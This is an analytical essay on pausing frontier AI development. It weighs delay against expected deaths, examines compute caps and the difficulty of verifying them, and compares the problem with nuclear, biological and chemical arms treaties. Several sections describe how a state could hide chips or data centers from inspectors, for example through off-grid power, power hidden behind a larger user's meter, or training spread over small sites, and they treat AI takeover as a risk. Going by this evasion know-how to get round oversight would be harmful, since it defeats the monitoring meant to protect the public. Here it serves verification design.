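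In the simplest version of the calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

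Those figures again compare launching now with never launching. The next version allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. One more year is worthwhile when

r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

Here P is the current risk from launching, and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. The death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards. The left side is the fall in risk from waiting, and the right side is approximately the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded.

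Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, because a constant rate at that level gives people an average of 40 more years of life. This greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. In a population of 8.2 billion, it implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people die old, so the annual death rate among those now alive is only about 0.7%, and it will rise slowly as they age. The third column below is from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column repeats the calculation with a rate of 1%, which is more realistic for the next decade or two.

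| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay, Bostrom | Best delay with a 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.2 years |

The correction matters most when safety research is slow but useful, as many alignment researchers would describe it. At a 20% risk, it lengthens the delay from months to nearly nine years. But few of these delays reach the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, and if research hardly reduces the risk, there is often no reason to wait.

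In one of Bostrom's later versions, people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and the best delay in the third row rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. Another version separates the time spent developing the AI from a deliberate pause before launch. It assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so the best policy is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

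That is nearly the opposite of a low training cap, mostly because the two proposals assume the danger begins at different points. In Bostrom's model nobody dies until people launch the system, so they can build it, study it and wait. Scher and colleagues think people might be unable to contain a sufficiently capable AI once it has been trained. If they are right, the decision that matters is whether to train the system, and the pause in Bostrom's plan would come after it.

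In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the model ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This is a strong objection to a company launching superintelligence on its own authority. It less clearly supports a cap, because people who would die during a long halt have not consented to that either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose.

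In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed, although the calculation leaves out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people were only one part of a plausible moral view, and that he would not endorse the conclusion all things considered. The paper draws no firm policy conclusion and lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where the public would have less oversight.

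A temporary halt could also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts the brief 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research with the bans on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests, which may never end. Under a permanent cap, the choice would again be between now and never, and Bostrom's 97% would apply, at least for people who share his hopes for medicine.

### A break-even calculation

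A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. The United Nations puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million expected lives among people now living. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If more capable AI would have prevented all of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 60 million deaths, and the expected lives saved by a one-point cut in risk would offset the deaths from a delay of about 16 months.

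AI would not prevent every death. Many people already die of treatable diseases because they can't get treatment. Only the additional deaths that a new, larger model would prevent count against a cap, since existing models and small medical ones would remain available. If those deaths are a share s of all deaths, the break-even delay for each percentage point is 82/(60 × s) years.

The comparison also depends on whether one counts lives or years of life. People who die in an extinction lose about 40 years each on average, so one percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 3.3 billion years of life. Those who die in an ordinary year are mostly old. If a cure would give them another 15 years on average (an illustrative figure), a year of deaths means at most 0.9 billion years lost.

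| Share of deaths that new AI would prevent | Delay worth one point of risk, counting lives | Counting years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 2.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 10% | 14 years | 36 years |
| 1% | 137 years | 364 years |

If AI gave everyone 1,400 years of life, as Bostrom supposes, a person who died during the delay would lose as much as one who died in an extinction. The break-even delay would return to about 16 months. Radical life extension therefore makes a permanent ban look terrible, but a temporary ban looks no worse than it did in the simplest calculation.

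If new AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths, a 20-year cap would result in 120 million more deaths, and would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points to make up for them. If AI would have prevented all deaths, the cap would have to cut the risk by almost 15 points, which is more than the whole 10% risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Under that assumption, removing a 10% risk completely would justify a delay of at most about 14 years. With Nora Belrose's estimate of a 1% to 2% risk, the maximum would be between one and three years.

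Slow drug trials reduce these losses less than they might seem to. If a cure would take ten years to reach patients after a model discovered it, delaying the model by a year still delays the cure by a year. The resulting deaths come later, when people can't easily trace them to the cap. Trials reduce the losses only if they are the bottleneck, so that a better model would not have brought the cure any sooner.

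### Counting future generations

All these figures leave out people who are not yet born. Counting the loss of one future generation as large as today's population doubles the weight of each point of extinction risk and the length of every break-even delay. If thousands of generations count, deaths during a delay become a very small part of the total. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before AI can help prevent it.

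In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger from AI against the danger from other causes, and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If, for example, other causes carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and good AI would remove it, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If only people now living counted, and AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 0.7 points. Giving weight to future generations therefore usually supports a longer delay, though not an unlimited one.

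Jones finds that putting more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk if AI extends lives. When γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical gains, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. But this again assumes that refusing the gamble means never having the technology. If people could get the same medicine 20 years later at a lower risk, later generations would lose very little from the delay, and most of the loss would fall on people alive today.

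## AI development outside the agreement

A cap gives up benefits for nothing if someone outside it builds a dangerous AI anyway. States that refuse to sign could train whatever they liked, and a member state could run a secret project while its official laboratories obeyed the rules. A cap might even make a takeover more likely if the most careful developers stopped and the least careful carried on. Scher and colleagues accept much of this objection and say that a halt must cover every country to be effective.

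### How much time a partial halt would buy

They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. More recent evidence suggests that the US lead over China is similar or shorter. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag by four months on average, which largely reflects Chinese developers because they make the best open-weight models.

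These figures are for catching up with the existing frontier, not for reaching the takeover threshold. Companies also progress faster when they have a leader to copy, so a Chinese company that caught up with paused American ones would probably slow down afterwards. An American pause might therefore delay the danger by more than six months, but it would also let someone else take the lead.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defense policy, argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and chips and gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. It also rejects the arms-control approach of counting and capping weapons, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. The MIRI draft avoids part of this criticism by counting chips and operations instead of AIs. It would also hold China to the same cap, while American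 companies would keep their better existing models. But Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would cede the American lead, and a government that prioritizes that lead has little reason to sign. NIPP's argument is strongest against one-sided restraint or a deal that nobody can verify.

### Why the height of the cap matters

A lower cap makes a forbidden training run cheaper and harder to detect. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, for around a million dollars. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 H100s to finish in the same time and would cost about a hundred times as much. MIRI says that ease of monitoring generally favors a higher cap, but it chose not to weigh this heavily. It also concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which monitoring starts, probably can't be monitored reliably.

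However, someone who breaks a low cap is still far from the frontier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the visibility of data centers of different sizes. The next table combines its findings with the time each site would need to reach MIRI's cap and the roughly 10^27 FLOP reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra. The power figure for the largest site is from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

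| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for so small a building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

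A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the cap in under two weeks but would take decades to match Astra. Inspectors could therefore miss many small violations without disaster, as long as they found the sites large enough to approach the danger level.

This advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold, a 10,000-chip site could match Astra in four months instead of about three years.

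A low cap also gives other countries little extra time to respond to a state that breaks it openly, because that state's largest data centers could be back at the old frontier within days. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen this breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI, and instead rely on other countries being willing to intervene quickly.

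### Finding hidden chips

An agreement based on chips has to stop owners from misusing monitored chips, keep new chips from escaping monitoring, and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding undeclared chips will be the first of these tasks to become unmanageable as the limits fall.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could track every chip from the factory, or halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

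Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers covers only 15% of the chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many unreported sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

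Satellites are good at finding data centers larger than about 10 MW. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all of those below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret.

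Electricity use can also help reveal hidden data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of only about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. But it also notes that some naval reactors produce more than the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need, so a state might power a large site off the grid. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers chips that draw power through the meter of a much larger user, such as a factory. A cluster of 20,000 chips drawing about 30 MW might be hidden this way.

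Dividing the chips among smaller sites helps the violator hide only if the number of possible hosts grows faster than the number of sites. Smaller clusters may fit in more places, but each added site is another that inspectors could find. Suppose a project uses ten of 10,000 possible hosts. Inspectors who visited hosts at random would need about 2,000 visits for a 90% chance of finding one. If the project used 100 of those hosts, they would need only about 230. If smaller clusters could hide in 100,000 hosts, the number of visits would go back up to about 2,300.

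Inspectors also need to know how long they have. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending. A run longer than T would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. At current rates T is about 4.5 months, so the paper's target is to find secret projects within that time. An effective halt would lengthen T, because research restrictions would slow improvements in methods and a secret project couldn't easily raise its spending. If only hardware kept improving, at the paper's rate of 1.37-fold a year, T would be about 3.2 years. A violator could then train for longer at a smaller, less visible site, but inspectors would also have longer to find it.

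A violator could also spread one training run over many small sites connected by the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models a difficult version of this, with at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, a home-grade connection, a two-year time limit, and authorities who monitor internet traffic and power use and inspect suspicious buildings. By MIRI's figure, one such site would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so ten sites could reach 10^25 in two years. Matching Astra would take a thousand sites and about $500 million of chips, even if the slow connections wasted no time. The MIRI draft would treat chips networked for a joint task as a single cluster, so such a network would be illegal, but each site alone would look like something the draft allows.

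Developers have already used distributed training to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade, inspectors might no longer be able to physically detect frontier training if distributed training keeps scaling up. It also describes how a developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a part too small to report.

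A project with a thousand sites would need many people to keep quiet, and human sources are probably the best way to detect methods that leave little physical trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that spies, whistleblowers and interviews could be ready within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data-center equipment and inspecting declared buildings for hidden rooms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that rules on data centers could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. This work can begin before there is a treaty. IFP, an American think tank on science and technology policy, recommends building a fully verifiable data center and developing ways to monitor other countries' compute without their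 cooperation.

### Smuggling and remote access

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the closest existing test of whether governments can keep AI chips from a determined buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

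Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on indictments and press reports and the other on the number and size of sellers on the Chinese gray market. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

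In principle, 660,000 H100s working together could perform 10^27 operations in 18 days. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, but one large group may be in one place. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report that American officials believed the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a data center in Inner Mongolia full of banned Nvidia chips. They weren't sure how it had obtained them. If the report is right, officials used intelligence to locate the chips after the controls had failed to stop them.

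This record suggests that any plan to deny chips to a country that refuses to cooperate would struggle. It is weaker evidence about an agreement that included China, because selling the banned chips isn't currently illegal there. Under a treaty, Chinese police could pursue the sellers and inspectors could visit the buyers. That would help against private smugglers, but not if the Chinese government itself was hiding the chips.

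Developers can also use chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data center. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its estimate because American rules generally allowed them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against using data centers in third countries to get around the export controls (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

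The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. The forecast suggests that controls can slow a developer considerably without stopping it, though it comes from unnamed sources and the rule is only weeks old.

### How large a secret project could grow

AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China prepared for a year before a deal like Plan A and both sides acted competently. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the result as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The project stresses that the estimate is uncertain and that its members had different intuitions about it.

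The median is as large as the biggest known data center, Colossus 2. Under Plan A, the hidden project would still be far behind legal developers, who would have most of the world's growing supply of chips. But no legal developer would be training at a comparable scale under a low cap, so a secret project of the same size could become the world leader, which makes such a project more tempting and more dangerous.

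Each year's delay in reaching an agreement gives a cheating state more chips to hide, because the world's stock is growing. Epoch AI's figures imply a stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The same percentages of that stock would be about 22,000 to 310,000 chips. The smaller number could match Astra's training compute in 17 months, and the larger in less than six weeks. Reaching ten times that compute would take almost 15 years with the smaller number and about one year with the larger.

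### From export controls to force

Scher and colleagues plan to bring in reluctant countries with rewards and pressure. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while non-members could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then take other steps to disrupt or slow the work. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development in other countries.

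Yudkowsky was more explicit in his 2023 TIME essay, where he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Such an attack might be feasible against a small state with one large site. Against a nuclear-armed state it could start a war that killed millions, and the attacker would have to be very sure that the site was dangerous. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programs that turned out not to exist. Evidence about a data center's purpose could easily be just as poor.

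*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares a coordinated halt with a world in which countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It rates the risk of war as low under the halt and high under the threats. Threats of sabotage also work only if rivals can see each other's projects, which would become harder if AI needed fewer chips. But the low rating for a halt seems to depend on most powerful states cooperating. If a major power refused to join, members would have to either let it continue or threaten it, and the halt would start to resemble the more dangerous world of sabotage threats.

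### Earlier arms agreements

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous technologies before, with very different systems of verification:

| Agreement | What outsiders check | Notable states outside | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Declared nuclear material, with wider access in many countries since the late 1990s | India, Israel, Pakistan | Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programs, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb |
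| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nothing routinely | Israel | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1989) | Reported production and trade, and gases in the atmosphere | None | Emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, rose in eastern China after 2012 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Chemical plants and the destruction of declared stocks | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |

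The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for limiting frontier-scale training, because nuclear weapons and frontier-scale training both need large facilities and rare equipment from a few suppliers. The treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers much lower than it would otherwise have been. But Iraq hid its program for years while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the full extent emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scher and colleagues point out that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement could be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. An AI agreement therefore might not be enough even if it stopped most states, which would be a success for a nuclear treaty.

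The biological convention is a better comparison for small training runs, which a violator could hide in an ordinary building. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three sponsors, yet its secret program employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors. Their role supports the emphasis on human sources, but the case shows that a great power can sign a ban and break it on this scale for well over a decade. As training methods improve, dangerous AI work could come to resemble the biological case more than the nuclear one.

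The MIRI draft borrows the chemical convention's challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at another member's request. No country has ever requested one under the convention, even when members accused each other of serious violations. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft instead requires its council to approve inspections, and the council generally decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather intelligence on the other independently.

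The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the four, and its threat to restrict trade with outsiders probably helped bring every country in. But manufacturers were also developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Cheating was easier to detect and correct than it would be with AI training. Scientists noticed the extra CFC-11 in the atmosphere in 2018, others traced much of it to eastern China the next year, and emissions then fell. A training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, and there may be no time to correct a violation that ends in a takeover. No substitute for superintelligence offers the same power, though existing models and specialized systems would meet some of the demand.

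Taiwan is a more hopeful precedent. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, since new chips would be hard to track under an agreement that left out TSMC.

### Would a state that believed the argument cheat?

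None of these weapons was likely to destroy the state that built it. A government that expected its own superintelligence to take control would gain nothing by building one first, so a government's temptation to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government counts an AI takeover as a loss of 100, domination by a rival as a loss of 50, and winning with safe AI as a gain of 20. Suppose also that it will build advanced AI first if it cheats. It then compares the expected result of cheating with the risk that its rival is already cheating.

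| Chance that building the AI leads to takeover | Expected result of cheating | The government cheats if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gain of 8 | 0% (it cheats anyway) |
| 25% | Loss of 10 | 16% |
| 50% | Loss of 40 | 53% |
| 90% | Loss of 88 | 93% |

A government that is nearly certain of disaster will hold back even if it strongly suspects its rival of cheating. One that puts the risk at 25% needs good evidence that the rival is complying, which verification is meant to provide. At a 10% risk, the same government would cheat even if it trusted everyone else completely. If it valued winning at only 5, a 10% risk would be enough to deter it, provided it trusted its rival. So governments that agree AI might cause extinction will keep to a cap only if they also think the risk outweighs what they could gain.

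A reader in the *AI 2040* discussion makes a similar point about a world where both governments know how to build superintelligence cheaply and neither can see what the other is doing. Each would have to refuse to build it even though the other might secretly build it, which requires a much stronger belief in the danger than signing a verified deal does.

A government that accepts the argument for a low cap might also cheat, because a training run slightly over the cap adds little danger. But rivals who discovered the run might respond with larger ones, and the cap would then lose its safety margin.

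AI Futures Project argues that a large secret effort wouldn't be worthwhile under Plan A, because it has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. A reader replies that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project never won. That is plausible for a government that doesn't take the danger seriously. But if the United States found out, the agreement would probably collapse, and China would be back in an open race against a country with more chips.
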